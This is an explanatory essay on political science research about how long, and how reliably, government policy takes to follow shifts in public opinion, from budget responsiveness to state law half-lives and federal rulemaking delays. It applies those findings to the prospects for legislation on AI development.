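If Americans came to want more domestic spending and nothing else changed, demand for more would fall by 31 percent in the first year and by 31 percent of the remainder in the second, leaving about half. Demand can take longer to halve because government is slow to act or because people don't notice that it has acted. Canadians reacted to spending less reliably than Americans or Britons did.

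All three countries use electoral systems that favour large parties. In *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections*, McGann, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Bartle (2022) published what they believe is the first in-depth study of a country with proportional representation, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes. They compared the Netherlands from 1975 to 2015 with Britain from 1970 to 2015. They measured policy by non-defence government spending as a share of GDP, and opinion by an index of survey answers about taxes and spending. They expressed shifts in the index in standard deviations, a unit based on the typical size of its swings.

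When Dutch opinion was one standard deviation to the left for a year, spending rose by a total of 0.96 percent of GDP over the next four years. The British figure was 0.44 percent. Most of the Dutch response came in the third year, which McGann and colleagues attribute to coalition bargaining and long consultations with unions and employers. The party leading the Dutch government made no reliable difference.

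In Britain, the governing party affected spending more than public opinion did. With opinion neutral, spending fell by 0.89 percent of GDP a year under the Conservatives and rose by 0.63 percent under Labour. Opinion had to move two standard deviations to the left before Conservative cuts stopped. Voters did not always punish a government for departing from public opinion, because they cared more about competence. A leftward shift of one standard deviation added 1.9 points to Labour's lead over the Conservatives, but a change of less than two points in voters' ratings of the two parties' competence could cancel that gain. British policy could therefore move away from public opinion for years, then overshoot in the other direction after a change of government.

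This is a less favourable picture of Britain than the two-year half-life, partly because that calculation leaves out the governing party's own preferences. Two countries are too few to show that proportional representation makes policy follow opinion more closely. But judging by the British record, the response to a new majority on AI could depend heavily on who is in office when that majority forms.

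### Majorities that don't get their way

The research described so far starts with subjects that pollsters asked about. Barabas (2016) revisited published work and found that responsiveness looks different if researchers start with issues on the national legislative agenda and then look for polls on them. Surveys often include no questions about the specific options that legislators are considering.

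Suppose a legislature deals with 100 issues and pollsters ask about 40 of them. If policy follows the majority on 26 of the 40, a researcher who starts from polls will report a success rate of 65 percent. If policy follows the majority on only half of the other 60, the true rate is 56 percent. In practice, the true rate is hard to estimate, because nobody knows what the majority thought about an issue without a poll, and on obscure issues most people may have had no opinion. Counting the unpolled issues would probably lower the rate, since pollsters prefer subjects in the news, where politicians have most reason to follow the public. The problem can also arise within a single subject, since a poll about slowing AI reveals little about what people think of the audit rules and reporting deadlines in an actual bill.

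In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used national surveys to estimate support in each American state for 39 policies, including some on abortion, health care and education, and compared the estimates with state law. States where a policy had more support were much more likely to have adopted it, but the law agreed with the majority only about half the time.

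Policy can follow opinion across states and still go against the majority in some of them. Suppose support for a licence requirement for training large AI models is 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85 percent in five states, and each state passes the law only when support exceeds 70 percent. The two most supportive states will have the law and the other three won't, so policy follows opinion across the five. But the majorities of 55 and 65 percent don't get the law they want.

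Some of the gap that Lax and Phillips found between state policy and public opinion may be delay rather than refusal, because Caughey and Warshaw found that state policy catches up with opinion in small steps over many years. Lax and Phillips also found that policy matches opinion better on salient issues, which is mildly encouraging if AI becomes one.

A yes-or-no question can also misrepresent what a majority wants. In *Muddled Majority*, the political scientist Larry Bartels cites President George W. Bush's tax cuts. Supporters often outnumbered opponents by two to one or more, but many surveys indicated that most Americans would have preferred smaller cuts that benefited more people. Depending on the question, a researcher could count the same law as a success or a failure of representation. Bartels thinks policymakers acted on the parts of public opinion that suited their aims. Legislators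 could do the same with AI, answering broad public worry with whichever rules they already favoured.

### Whose opinions count

In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) concluded that when affluent Americans disagree with everyone else, policy responds to the affluent and hardly at all to others. Gilens collected polls on 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and estimated support for each among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He checked whether government adopted each change within four years.

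At first, policy adoption seemed to rise with support in every income group, though more steeply for the affluent (an estimate of 0.49) than for the poor (0.31). But the groups usually agreed, and support among the affluent correlated at 0.94 with support in the middle and 0.84 with support among the poor. To separate their influence, Gilens kept only the policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 points. Among these policies, adoption still rose with support among the affluent but had almost no relation to what poor or middle-income people wanted.

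Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used the same cases to measure how much policymaking favours the status quo. When a narrow majority of the public favoured a change, government adopted it about 30 percent of the time. When 80 percent favoured it, the rate was only 43 percent. If AI were a typical issue, a new law that 80 percent of the public favoured would have less than an even chance of passing within four years.

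Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that Gilens created his result on income by discarding the policies on which the groups agreed. The problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within separate groups disappears or reverses when someone pools them. An invented legislature shows how this can happen. It considers equal numbers of four kinds of proposal:

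| Who is keener | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The affluent | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| The poor | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| The poor | 60% | 80% | 30% |

Among proposals that the affluent prefer, and also among those that the poor prefer, 30 more points of support from either income group go with 15 more points of adoption. But if a researcher fits one line through all four rows, the same increase in support appears to go with about 17 more points of adoption when it comes from the affluent and about 3 when it comes from the poor. Enns finds this paradox in Gilens's data.

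Enns does not claim to show that all income groups have equal influence. In the invented example, proposals that the affluent prefer still pass more often than equally popular proposals that the poor prefer. That might be because the affluent have more influence, or because the proposals differ in some other way, such as cost. Enns concludes that Gilens's data cannot settle the question. He does find that policy change reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for the positions of organised interest groups.

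Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by other methods. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed Gilens's data in 2017 and found only 185 policies on which majorities of the affluent and the middle class disagreed. The affluent won on 53 percent of them, which Strength In Numbers, a podcast about polling and politics, describes as close to a coin flip. Enns also cites a study by Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013), which compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. The study did not find that people with lower incomes had less representation.

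None of these researchers measured the influence of the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes is about what two public school teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. Page and Gilens suspect that much of the influence they detected belongs to multimillionaires and billionaires, but ordinary polls include too few of them to test this. The dispute therefore leaves open how much influence AI companies' founders and investors have. They could lose a great deal from a law that slowed development.

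If rich and poor agree about AI, as they do about most policies, it matters less which side of the dispute is right. Changing the status quo would be hard either way, but major laws can pass even when policy follows opinion only weakly on average. In *Holding Politicians Accountable*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias replied to Gilens that measured responsiveness was lowest in the mid-1960s, when Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, and highest in 2001–2004.

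### Whether opinion caused the policy

Opinion and policy can move together because both react to the same event. After a serious AI accident, voters might turn against the technology and officials might tighten the rules, but the officials might have done so regardless of what voters thought. Soroka and Wlezien concede that their estimates cannot rule this out. Their B shows that spending follows preferences statistically, which does not establish that politicians were responding to the public.

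Timing can rule out some explanations. If opinion shifts in March and a law passes in November, the law did not cause the shift, unless people were reacting to news that it was coming. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion is often a "proximate cause" of policy and affects policy more than policy affects opinion. But a proximate cause is only the most immediate one, and an event or a politician's campaign may have moved opinion first.

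Even when opinion changes before policy, the same event may have caused both changes. An accident might change voters' minds within a week, while officials with the same worries needed a year to draft a law. The timing would make it look as though officials had waited for the public.

Researchers have tried to work out who influences whom by looking at shorter periods. *Who Leads?*, a study of social media, compares how much attention members of Congress and the public gave to different issues. After Republican supporters increased their attention to an issue by 10 points, members of Congress from both parties increased theirs by a total of about 3 points within 15 days. When members of Congress increased their attention by the same amount, Republican supporters followed by only 0.75 to 1.25 points. The public also had more influence on Congress than the reverse in the other comparisons,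 but the gap was smaller. However, the study measures attention, not legislation, and breaking news could have driven both sides if the public posted about it sooner.

An experiment can avoid the problem of common causes, because the researchers decide what officials learn about public opinion. *Responding to whom?* varied the positions of voters, environmental groups and business groups and measured how likely politicians were to favour a proposal. Politicians' prior agreement with the proposal strongly predicted whether they favoured it. The weakness of such experiments is that politicians face no donors or party leaders when they answer a survey.

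Why a law passed might not matter for preventing a loss of control. If an accident frightened both officials and voters, a law that officials wrote out of their own fear would slow AI as much as one they wrote to satisfy voters. The cause matters more for forecasting. If many of the past matches between opinion and policy occurred because the same events moved both voters and officials, a gradual rise in public concern about AI, with no accident to alarm officials, would lead to less legislation than the correlations imply.

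### Checking a claim about one issue

Someone who says that policy follows opinion on a particular issue, such as AI, should be able to answer these questions:

- Did people change what they want, or did their answers change because policy had moved?
- How big was the shift in opinion, and did it last?
- Did pollsters ask about the measure that legislators actually considered, and did differently worded questions give the same result?
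- Does the evidence include times when a majority wanted a change and government did nothing?
- How far is policy from what the public wants, apart from the direction it moved?
- Would the party in power probably have done the same thing anyway?
- Did some event come just before both changes, and would it have moved officials without any pressure from voters?

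## How many years policy takes to follow opinion

After a lasting shift in public opinion, policy usually starts to move within a year or two, but it can take decades to finish moving. Research on American state law since 1936 implies that, for social policy outside the South, half of the eventual response takes about 10 years and 95 percent takes about 45. These figures are averages over many policies, so a single law may pass much sooner or never.

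### Congress, the president and the courts

Studies of national policy often compare its general direction with that of public opinion. According to *Opinion and Policy* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1994), this is because pollsters rarely ask about the detailed provisions legislators choose between, and most people have no real views on them. But many people do have meaningful views about whether government should do more or less. Stimson and his co-authors argue that each detailed decision reflects some of the movement in those general views, because the officials who make it "feel bound by citizen preferences".

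A year later, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, tested this on the House of Representatives, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court. They built several measures of how liberal each institution's actions were. Their data included the record of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court.

They then modelled policy as the result of both selection and adaptation, and found that it responded to changes in opinion in all four institutions and in government as a whole. As they had expected from the design of the Constitution, the strength and channel of the response varied between institutions.

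The Constitution gives the four institutions different timetables. Every House seat is up for election every two years and the presidency every four. Only a third of Senate seats are up at each congressional election, so electing the whole Senate takes six years. Supreme Court justices serve for life. If public opinion worked only by changing who holds office, the House could reflect a new majority within about two years, while the Court might take decades.

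An institution can also count as responsive by these measures when no law has changed. For example, the House might move sharply in the direction voters want while the Senate blocks every bill. How long opinion takes to produce laws matters more for AI development.

*The Macro Polity* deals with laws directly. *Public Opinion at the Macro Level* (Erikson 2012) restates its argument and extends some of the data. The book's index is the number of liberal laws minus the number of conservative laws in each two-year Congress from 1953–54 to 1995–96, based on a list of important statutes compiled by political scientist David Mayhew. The researchers later extended it through George W. Bush's presidency. The average Congress passed about five more liberal laws than conservative ones.

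Erikson reports that each percentage point of change in policy mood eventually produces about three major laws. A lasting shift of two points would therefore produce about six, slightly more than the net output of an average Congress. But those laws could be about anything from health care to water pollution, so we can't use the estimate to predict when a law on a particular subject would pass.

Erikson compares the laws of each presidential term with mood during the term before, so the laws of 1965–68, under Lyndon Johnson, are paired with the mood of 1961–64. Across terms, laws and earlier mood match very closely, but this doesn't mean that laws take four years to follow opinion. The gap between a poll in one term and a law in the next can be as short as a month (December 1964 to January 1965) or as long as almost eight years (January 1961 to December 1968). With only about a dozen terms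 to compare, the method can't reliably distinguish a typical delay of three years from one of five.

George W. Bush's presidency was an exception, because laws became more conservative than the change in mood would have predicted. Demand for liberal policy built up, and Erikson thinks this arguably contributed a great deal to Barack Obama's election in 2008.

Erikson concedes that the public can wait a "frustrating length of time" for what it wants. He takes some comfort from the thermostatic model, in which a larger gap between policy and opinion eventually leads to a sharper correction. That is reassuring about taxes or welfare, which a later Congress can change back, but much less so about issues where the damage might be irreversible before the correction arrives.

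### State law since 1936

Caughey and Warshaw had far more evidence because they studied the 50 states, each with its own record of opinion and policy. Their data covered about 1.5 million survey respondents and nearly 150 policies between 1936 and 2014. Comparing states within the same year also helps separate the effect of opinion from the effect of national events such as wars and recessions.

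In simplified form, their model is

policy(t) = φ policy(t−1) + β opinion(t−1)

Here t is the year, and both policy and opinion run from conservative to liberal. φ is the share of last year's policy position that carries over into this year, and β is the effect of one unit of last year's opinion on this year's policy. For social policy outside the South, φ was 0.935 and β was 0.036. The South is a special case because, for roughly the first three decades of the period, much of it had one-party rule and kept most Black citizens from voting.

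Suppose that policy has settled at some level, and opinion then becomes one unit more liberal and stays there. After a year, policy has risen by β, or 0.036. In the second year, policy keeps φ of that rise and gains another β, so the total is β(1 + φ), or about 0.070. After n years the total is

β(1 + φ + φ² + … + φⁿ⁻¹) = β(1 − φⁿ) / (1 − φ)

Because φ is less than 1, φⁿ shrinks towards zero as the years pass. The total therefore approaches

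β / (1 − φ) = 0.036 / 0.065 ≈ 0.55

This is the long-run effect of a one-unit shift in opinion. Dividing the total after n years by the long-run effect leaves 1 − φⁿ, the share of the eventual response that has happened by then. Half of it has happened when φⁿ = 0.5, so the half-life is

n = ln 0.5 / ln φ = −0.693 / −0.0672 ≈ 10.3 years

Replacing 0.5 with 0.05 gives the time for 95 percent of the response, which is about 45 years.

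| Years after the shift in opinion | Rise in policy | Share of eventual response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0.070 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.131 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.271 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.409 | 74% |
| 45 | 0.527 | 95% |

A state would complete less than a quarter of its response within a governor's typical four-year term. The opinion and policy scales have different units, so the long-run effect of 0.55 doesn't mean that policy ends up 55 percent of the way to what people want.

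The half-life is sensitive to small errors in φ, as these alternative values show:

| φ | Half-life | Time for 95% of the response | Share after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.920 | 8 years | 36 years | 28% |
| 0.935 | 10 years | 45 years | 24% |
| 0.950 | 14 years | 58 years | 19% |

The time policy takes to complete 95 percent of its response differs by more than two decades between the top and bottom rows, but the share completed after four years differs by only about nine percentage points. The model is therefore more reliable for estimating change over the next few years than for estimating when the response will be complete.

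The 45-year figure is also less certain because it comes from running a year-to-year equation forward, and the data cover less than two 45-year periods. It also depends on opinion shifting once and then staying put for 45 years, which seems unlikely on most issues.

The equation also assumes that policy responds most in the first year and less in each year after that. If legislatures usually ignored a new majority for three years and then acted, the equation would still spread their action over the whole period. The 6.5 percent in the first year is partly a product of that assumption.

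Caughey and Warshaw found a weaker response on economic issues than on social ones. AI law would restrict businesses, so it may resemble the economic issues more. A weaker response isn't necessarily slower, because the half-life in the equation depends only on φ. β determines how far policy moves, so policy in a state with a small β would move only a little, even after a century.

The difference between size and speed also matters for interpreting Caughey and Warshaw's later book, *Dynamic Democracy* (2022), which examines how parties and elections affect the link between opinion and state policy. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Can State Politicians Be Held Accountable to the Public*, Warshaw discussed their finding that state policy has become more representative of the public and more responsive to it. If so, an average over all years since 1936 probably understates how much states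 respond now.

If β doubles to 0.072 and φ is unchanged, the half-life is still 10.3 years, because policy moves twice as fast and has twice as far to go. But a reform that requires policy to rise by 0.2 units now takes a state about three years instead of nearly seven. Anyone who needs a certain amount of policy change by a certain date therefore needs to know both β and φ, not only the half-life.

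Caughey and Warshaw describe their results as mostly reassuring but ambiguous in some respects. Caughey told MIT News that policy tends to move into line with what the public wants "over the long term". A response that takes decades may be good enough for someone judging the health of democracy, but it would be little help to voters who had only five years.

### Whether voters have to wait for an election

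Achen and Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for Realists*, argue that voters change policy almost entirely by replacing the party in power. Caughey and Warshaw found that changes in party control accounted for only 5 to 10 percent of the effect of opinion on state policy. If Achen and Bartels are right, a new majority of voters has to wait at least until the next election, and win it, before policy changes. If most of the response instead comes from politicians adapting to opinion, policy can start to change while the same party is still in office.

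Both sides can find support in *The Macro Polity* (Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson 2001). Its chapter "Public Opinion and Policy Making" describes the electoral route: the public elects more Democrats when its mood is liberal and more Republicans when it is conservative, and the winners pass their own agenda. Achen and Bartels emphasise the book's finding that policy shifted substantially when control passed from one party to the other, while Erikson emphasises that mood still affected laws after controlling for which party held office.

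Achen and Bartels doubt that politicians have much reason to anticipate voters. They cite research on Barry Goldwater and George McGovern, who lost the 1964 and 1972 presidential elections by landslides. It suggests that their extreme positions, which many people blamed for the defeats, probably lost them only a few points and that the economy mattered more. Politicians who lose so few votes by departing from public opinion might not hurry to follow it.

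They also argue that voters often take their views from the candidate they already support. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting people invest some of their Social Security funds in the stock market. In a typical battleground area, the Bush and Gore campaigns together ran about 200 advertisements on the subject in the final week. Over the campaign, the correlation between people's views on the proposal and their choice of candidate more than doubled, which made it look as though many had decided to vote on the issue.

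The political scientist Gabriel Lenz checked this with repeated interviews of the same people. Hardly anyone had switched candidates because of Social Security. Instead, Bush and Gore supporters had learned their candidate's position and adopted it. A similar campaign over AI could leave voters' opinions on AI divided by candidate, even if AI had little effect on who won.

*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) reaches a conclusion closer to that of Achen and Bartels. Voters *affect* policies if competition for votes pulls candidates towards the centre, but only *elect* policies if they can do no more than choose between those the candidates would pursue anyway. Lee and colleagues studied close House elections, where luck largely decides who wins, and concluded that voters mostly elect policies.

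Even if only selection works, a small shift in opinion can have a large effect. In Erikson's example, Republicans took control of the House in 2010 after a national swing of eight percentage points in two years. But the party that wins may not be the one whose policies the public wants. Erikson found almost no correlation over time between policy mood and the share of Americans who identify with each party. Party identification depends largely on how well things go under each president, while mood reacts to policy. A growing economy might therefore lead voters who want stricter regulation to re-elect a party that opposes it.

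Caughey and Warshaw's result suggests the opposite. Party control would account for only about 0.002 to 0.004 of their 0.036 estimate for social policy. Selection could account for more only if opinion strongly affected which party wins and the winning party strongly affected state policy soon afterwards.

The other 90 to 95 percent may not all be adaptation. Some could be selection that leaves the same party in control, as when primary voters replace moderate legislators with more radical ones or older members retire. Something other than opinion, such as an interest group's campaign, could also influence voters and legislators at the same time.

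State politicians also adapt a lot to voters who hardly notice them, which is puzzling. Steven Rogers, a political scientist at St. Louis University who appeared in the same Niskanen Center episode as Warshaw, finds that voters don't know enough about state politicians to hold them accountable, partly because state news media have declined. Erikson considers whether politicians follow opinion only because they overestimate how closely voters watch them. He rejects this for Congress because the public's mood reacts to the laws Congress passes. State legislatures get less attention, so this mistake could explain more of why state politicians follow opinion.

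Party control may matter more in Washington than in the states. The Niskanen Center's *Which Groups Win Policy Under Each Party* describes research on national policy from 2006 to 2022, which found that racial groups differed only slightly overall in how often they got the policies they wanted. But these differences varied a lot with which party held the presidency or the Senate, and racial and ethnic minorities lost more often than white Americans when Republicans were in control. Caughey and Warshaw's estimate of 5 to 10 percent is therefore probably too low for a federal law on a subject that divides the parties.

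If a majority opinion forms at a random time, the next congressional election is one year away on average, and the next presidential election is two years away. The winners take office about two months later. If each election had a 50% chance of bringing in a party willing to act, the average wait for such a party to win would be three years for Congress and six for the presidency, not counting the time needed to draft a law.

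Adaptation can also be slow. Most of the response that Caughey and Warshaw measured happened without a change of party control, and it still had a half-life of 10 years on social policy, so waiting for the other party to win probably isn't the main reason state policy moves so slowly.

### Reconciling the short and long estimates

The one-year delay for budgets is the time until spending starts to respond, while the 45-year delay for state law is the time until the response is nearly complete. In Caughey and Warshaw's model, state policy also starts to respond after a year. It is fairer to compare how much of the remaining distance policy covers each year. For budgets, a rough equivalent is Soroka and Wlezien's estimate that 31 percent of a new demand for American domestic spending disappears each year.

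| | Share of the remaining distance covered each year | Half of the response | 95% of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| American domestic spending | 31% | 2 years | 8 years |
| State social policy outside the South | 6.5% | 10 years | 45 years |

On this basis, state policy is about five times slower than spending. The comparison is approximate because the spending figure measures how fast demand fades, while the state figure measures how fast policy moves. Some difference is to be expected, because budgets have an annual deadline and a broad policy scale includes many old statutes.

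Neither row shows how long a single law takes to follow opinion. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes punctuated-equilibrium theory, the idea that government programmes mostly stay the same from year to year but sometimes change dramatically. An average over many such programmes would look smooth even if each one changed all at once.

The chance of reform for a particular law can differ widely from the average, as an invented example shows. Suppose a majority has come to dislike 100 of a state's laws, and the legislature either reforms a law completely or leaves it alone. Ten of the laws are salient, and each has a 40 percent chance of reform in any year. The other 90 each have a 5 percent chance.

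| Years | Salient laws reformed | Other laws reformed | All laws reformed | Caughey and Warshaw's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 19% | 25% | 24% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% | 46% | 49% |

The last two columns are close, so a researcher who saw only the average could not tell that most of the salient laws had changed within two years. Salient laws could instead be the slower ones, perhaps because they attract more organised opposition. If they had a 2 percent chance of reform each year and the others had 7 percent, the average would be 13, 23 and 48 percent, again close to Caughey and Warshaw's equation, but only 8 percent of the salient laws would have changed after four years.

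The evidence that policy matches opinion better on salient issues makes the faster version more plausible. However, that research mostly measured whether policy and opinion agreed or moved in the same direction, not how many years a law took to pass.

Gilens and Page's figures for how often government adopted a proposed change within four years give a rough idea of the wait for a single law. If the chance of adoption were the same every year, the figures for other periods would be as follows:

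| Public support | Adopted within 2 years | Within 4 years (observed) | Within 10 years | Time until half are adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow majority | 16% | 30% | 59% | 8 years |
| 80% | 25% | 43% | 75% | 5 years |

These figures count from the first poll about a proposal, but a majority may have formed earlier. If most people had already wanted a law for three years when a pollster first asked about it, the figures would leave out those years, so the full wait could be longer than the table suggests.

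Assuming a constant chance is also optimistic. Legislators probably pass the easiest proposals early, and some popular proposals have no realistic chance of passing. If so, fewer would pass in later years than the table implies, and the share adopted might never reach half.

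## Where the delay arises and what shortens it

A demand for stricter AI law passes through several stages before it changes what companies do. Voters notice a problem, legislators take it up, a bill passes, the law takes effect, an agency writes detailed rules and inspectors enforce them. Writing the rules is the best-measured stage and is often slow, averaging about four years in one official American sample. There is no typical time for an issue to reach the legislative agenda, since some get there within weeks and others never do.

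### Getting onto the agenda

Politicians can notice a new worry quickly. In the social media research on Congress, members' attention followed that of their supporters within about 15 days. Turning attention into law takes longer because of *institutional friction*, the difficulty that formal rules and limited attention add to any change. A president can give a speech about AI next week, but a statute needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature.

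In one of the papers in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson measured the effect of friction in the United States from the late 1940s to about 2000. They used a Gallup question that asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, and sorted the answers into topics such as energy, health and crime. For each topic, they correlated the share of people who named it with the amount of government activity on it, year by year. These are the averages across topics:

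| Government activity | Average correlation with public concern |
|---|---|
| President's State of the Union speech | 0.37 |
| Congressional hearings | 0.32 |
| Bills introduced in Congress | 0.30 |
| Executive orders | 0.14 |
| Statutes | 0.13 |

The average correlation of 0.13 is close to zero, but it includes topics that hardly anyone names as a concern, such as public lands. The correlations were higher for statutes on topics that have worried many people: 0.53 for defence and international affairs, 0.38 for energy and 0.36 for health. If AI became a leading public concern, its correlation would probably be higher than average too.

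Executive orders need no vote in Congress, yet they followed public concern hardly better than statutes did, so friction can't be the only influence. Jones and his co-authors had expected visibility to matter too. Millions of people watch the State of the Union speech, while most executive orders get little notice.

The figures also can't distinguish a slow response from no response. The correlation would be lower whether a law passed three years after the public became worried or never passed at all. The figures measure only attention, so a hearing on AI counts the same whether its chair wants to restrict the technology or subsidise it.

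Bevan and Jennings (2014), in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, compared the United States and Britain from 1951 to 2003 and found that public priorities affected executive speeches more than they affected laws and budgets. The weak result for budgets doesn't contradict the evidence that spending follows opinion within about a year, because that evidence concerns whether people want more spending. Someone can call crime the country's biggest problem without wanting to spend more on it.

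*Dynamic Agenda Representation in Comparative Perspective* (Bevan and Jennings, 2013), a study of six countries, again found that governments responded more strongly to public priorities in speeches than in legislation. It also found that national governments in more federal countries responded more to those priorities. Soroka's finding that people in such countries react less to spending is about the public's response to policy, which depends on whether people notice what government has done.

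### Why policy stands still and then jumps

Congress can handle only a few major issues at a time. It leaves the rest to small communities of specialists, such as committee members, agency officials and interest groups, who mostly make minor adjustments. When a single interest dominates one of these communities, *Essays on Policy Dynamics* calls it a policy monopoly. Civilian nuclear power had one while people associated the technology with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents drew attention to accidents and environmental damage.

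Friction delays change and can make the eventual change larger. Jones, Baumgartner and True (2002), in *Policy Macropunctuations*, argue that decision-makers keep seeing a problem the same way until something forces them to reconsider. By then, a modest adjustment may not be enough.

Suppose voters' preferred strictness for AI law starts at 2 and rises by half a point a year. One legislature adjusts the law every year. In the other, changing the law is so difficult that legislators act only when the gap between the law and voters' preference reaches three points, and then they close it completely.

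| Year | Preferred level, P\* | Law without friction | Law with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In year 6, the second legislature would pass the biggest reform in either country, but anyone who judged it by its record in year 5 would conclude that it ignored voters.

Something similar happened with American crime policy, in which the federal government played only a modest part before the late 1960s. Then press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings peaked together, and in 1968 Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act. Inflation-adjusted federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972.

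The theory explains why such jumps happen but, as its authors acknowledge, can't predict when the next one will come on a particular issue. Not every jump is a delayed response to voters. Jones and colleagues found two dramatic shifts in domestic spending since the Second World War and argue that public opinion, party control and economic growth don't explain the pattern. A long period without AI legislation would therefore be poor evidence that none was coming, but it wouldn't show that pressure was building towards a large reform either.

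### Passing a bill

Once legislators have introduced a bill, its progress is easier to time. In *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process* (2015), Hughes and Carlson studied important American bills from 1949 to 2010. They classed a bill as important if it was in the quarter with the most coverage in a yearly record of Congress. They counted the days from introduction to final passage, or to the end of the two-year Congress if the bill failed. Their article for general readers, *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower* (2015), covers more than 2,200 bills. Important bills took about 60 days longer when different parties controlled the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress. Divided government slowed bills only when the parties were moderately or highly polarised.

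Sixty days is a small part of most estimates of policy lag, but it covers only time between a bill's introduction and its signature. The Affordable Care Act took 187 days by that count, although the debate had begun long before anyone introduced the bill. The count also restarts when a proposal fails in one Congress and returns in the next. Divided government may have a larger effect by keeping bills from passing than by slowing the ones that do.

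The electoral calendar sets several deadlines. Every unfinished bill in Congress dies at the end of the two-year term, which gives opponents a reason to stall. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, describes the same tactic in state legislatures, where a bill can die just because the session runs out of time. It adds that a deadline can also help an unpopular bill pass as part of a larger package.

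Voters wait at most two years for an election if the House is blocking a law, nearly four if a president who has just taken office is, and almost six if newly elected senators are. Congress can override a president's veto sooner, but only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Parliamentary systems can be much faster or slower. A British government with a secure majority can pass an urgent law in days. Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. But if that government opposes a law, voters may have to wait about five years for a general election, with no midterm vote. When no party wins a majority, the parties may first have to negotiate a coalition. Belgium went 541 days without a new government after its June 2010 election.

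The American system also has more *veto points*, places where someone can stop a proposal. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70 percent chance of approving a bill. If they decide independently, the bill has a 34 percent chance of becoming law. If one party controls all three and its members agree, the chance could be close to 70 percent. Extra veto points therefore matter most when the people who hold them disagree.

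Veto points don't always make government less responsive. Maedgen and Wlezien (2024), in *Institutional Friction and Policy Responsiveness*, report that coalition governments tend to respond less to opinion between elections, but that dividing power between the executive and the legislature appears to increase responsiveness. Soroka and Wlezien had expected this because Congress can correct the president. Divided power could delay an AI law, but it could also later protect that law from a president who wanted to repeal it.

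### From statute to enforcement

An American statute takes effect when the president signs it, unless it gives another date. Legislators therefore choose any delay at this stage, often to give companies time to prepare or to win a few more votes. Even after a statute takes effect, it may change little until an agency writes the detailed rules.

The agency first investigates the problem and drafts a proposed rule. For significant rules, most agencies must then send the draft to a White House office for review. The agency publishes the proposal, invites public comments, responds to them, revises the rule and usually goes through a second review. The final rule must normally wait at least 30 days before taking effect, or 60 days if it's major, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Energy Department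 allows 75 days for some major rules, which GAO says gives Congress more time to receive and process them.

Most of the delay comes before that. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) timed 16 rules from four agencies, and its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) timed 58 standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study of rules with large economic effects by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

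| Rules | Average time to final rule |
|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (4 rules) | Just over 1 year |
| Department of Transportation (4 rules) | Just over 3 years |
| Environmental Protection Agency (4 rules) | 5.5 years |
| Food and Drug Administration (4 rules) | 7 years |
| All 16 rules | Just over 4 years |
| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | 7 years 9 months |
| Public Citizen's economically significant rules | About 2.5 years |

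The averages differ partly because the researchers started counting at different points. Public Citizen started when a rule first appeared on the government's published agenda, while GAO's 2009 report used each agency's own estimate of when work began. Staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before that. GAO's 16 rules also aren't representative of all federal rules, and they took from about one year to nearly 14.

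Complexity explained less of the variation in how long the 16 rules took than one might expect, since some minor rules took as long as major ones. The Department of Transportation finished one of the 16, its requirements for human space flight, in just under two years. That rule is especially relevant to AI because it dealt with a new technology and a small industry.

The process can be much slower at OSHA, where more than a quarter of the standards completed between 1981 and 2010 took over ten years, according to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee. A standard for scaffolding took 19 years. A GAO official told Insurance Journal (*OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules*, 2012) that OSHA sometimes starts on a set of rules and then puts it aside for years to work on something else.

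Business opposition adds to the delay. Companies can challenge a rule in court, and OSHA has to do extra work in advance because judges examine its evidence closely. It lost twice in court over its first benzene standards, and Congress overturned its ergonomics rule after the agency had finished it. A lawyer for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Insurance Journal that OSHA causes some of this itself by consulting employers too late. If that's right, talking to AI companies earlier could prevent some disputes, though not those with a company that wants no rule at all.

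Poor information slows an agency too. OSHA has to make time-consuming site visits to learn about hazards, whereas federal mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year and already know a lot about conditions there. An AI regulator without regular access to the companies' systems would be in OSHA's position.

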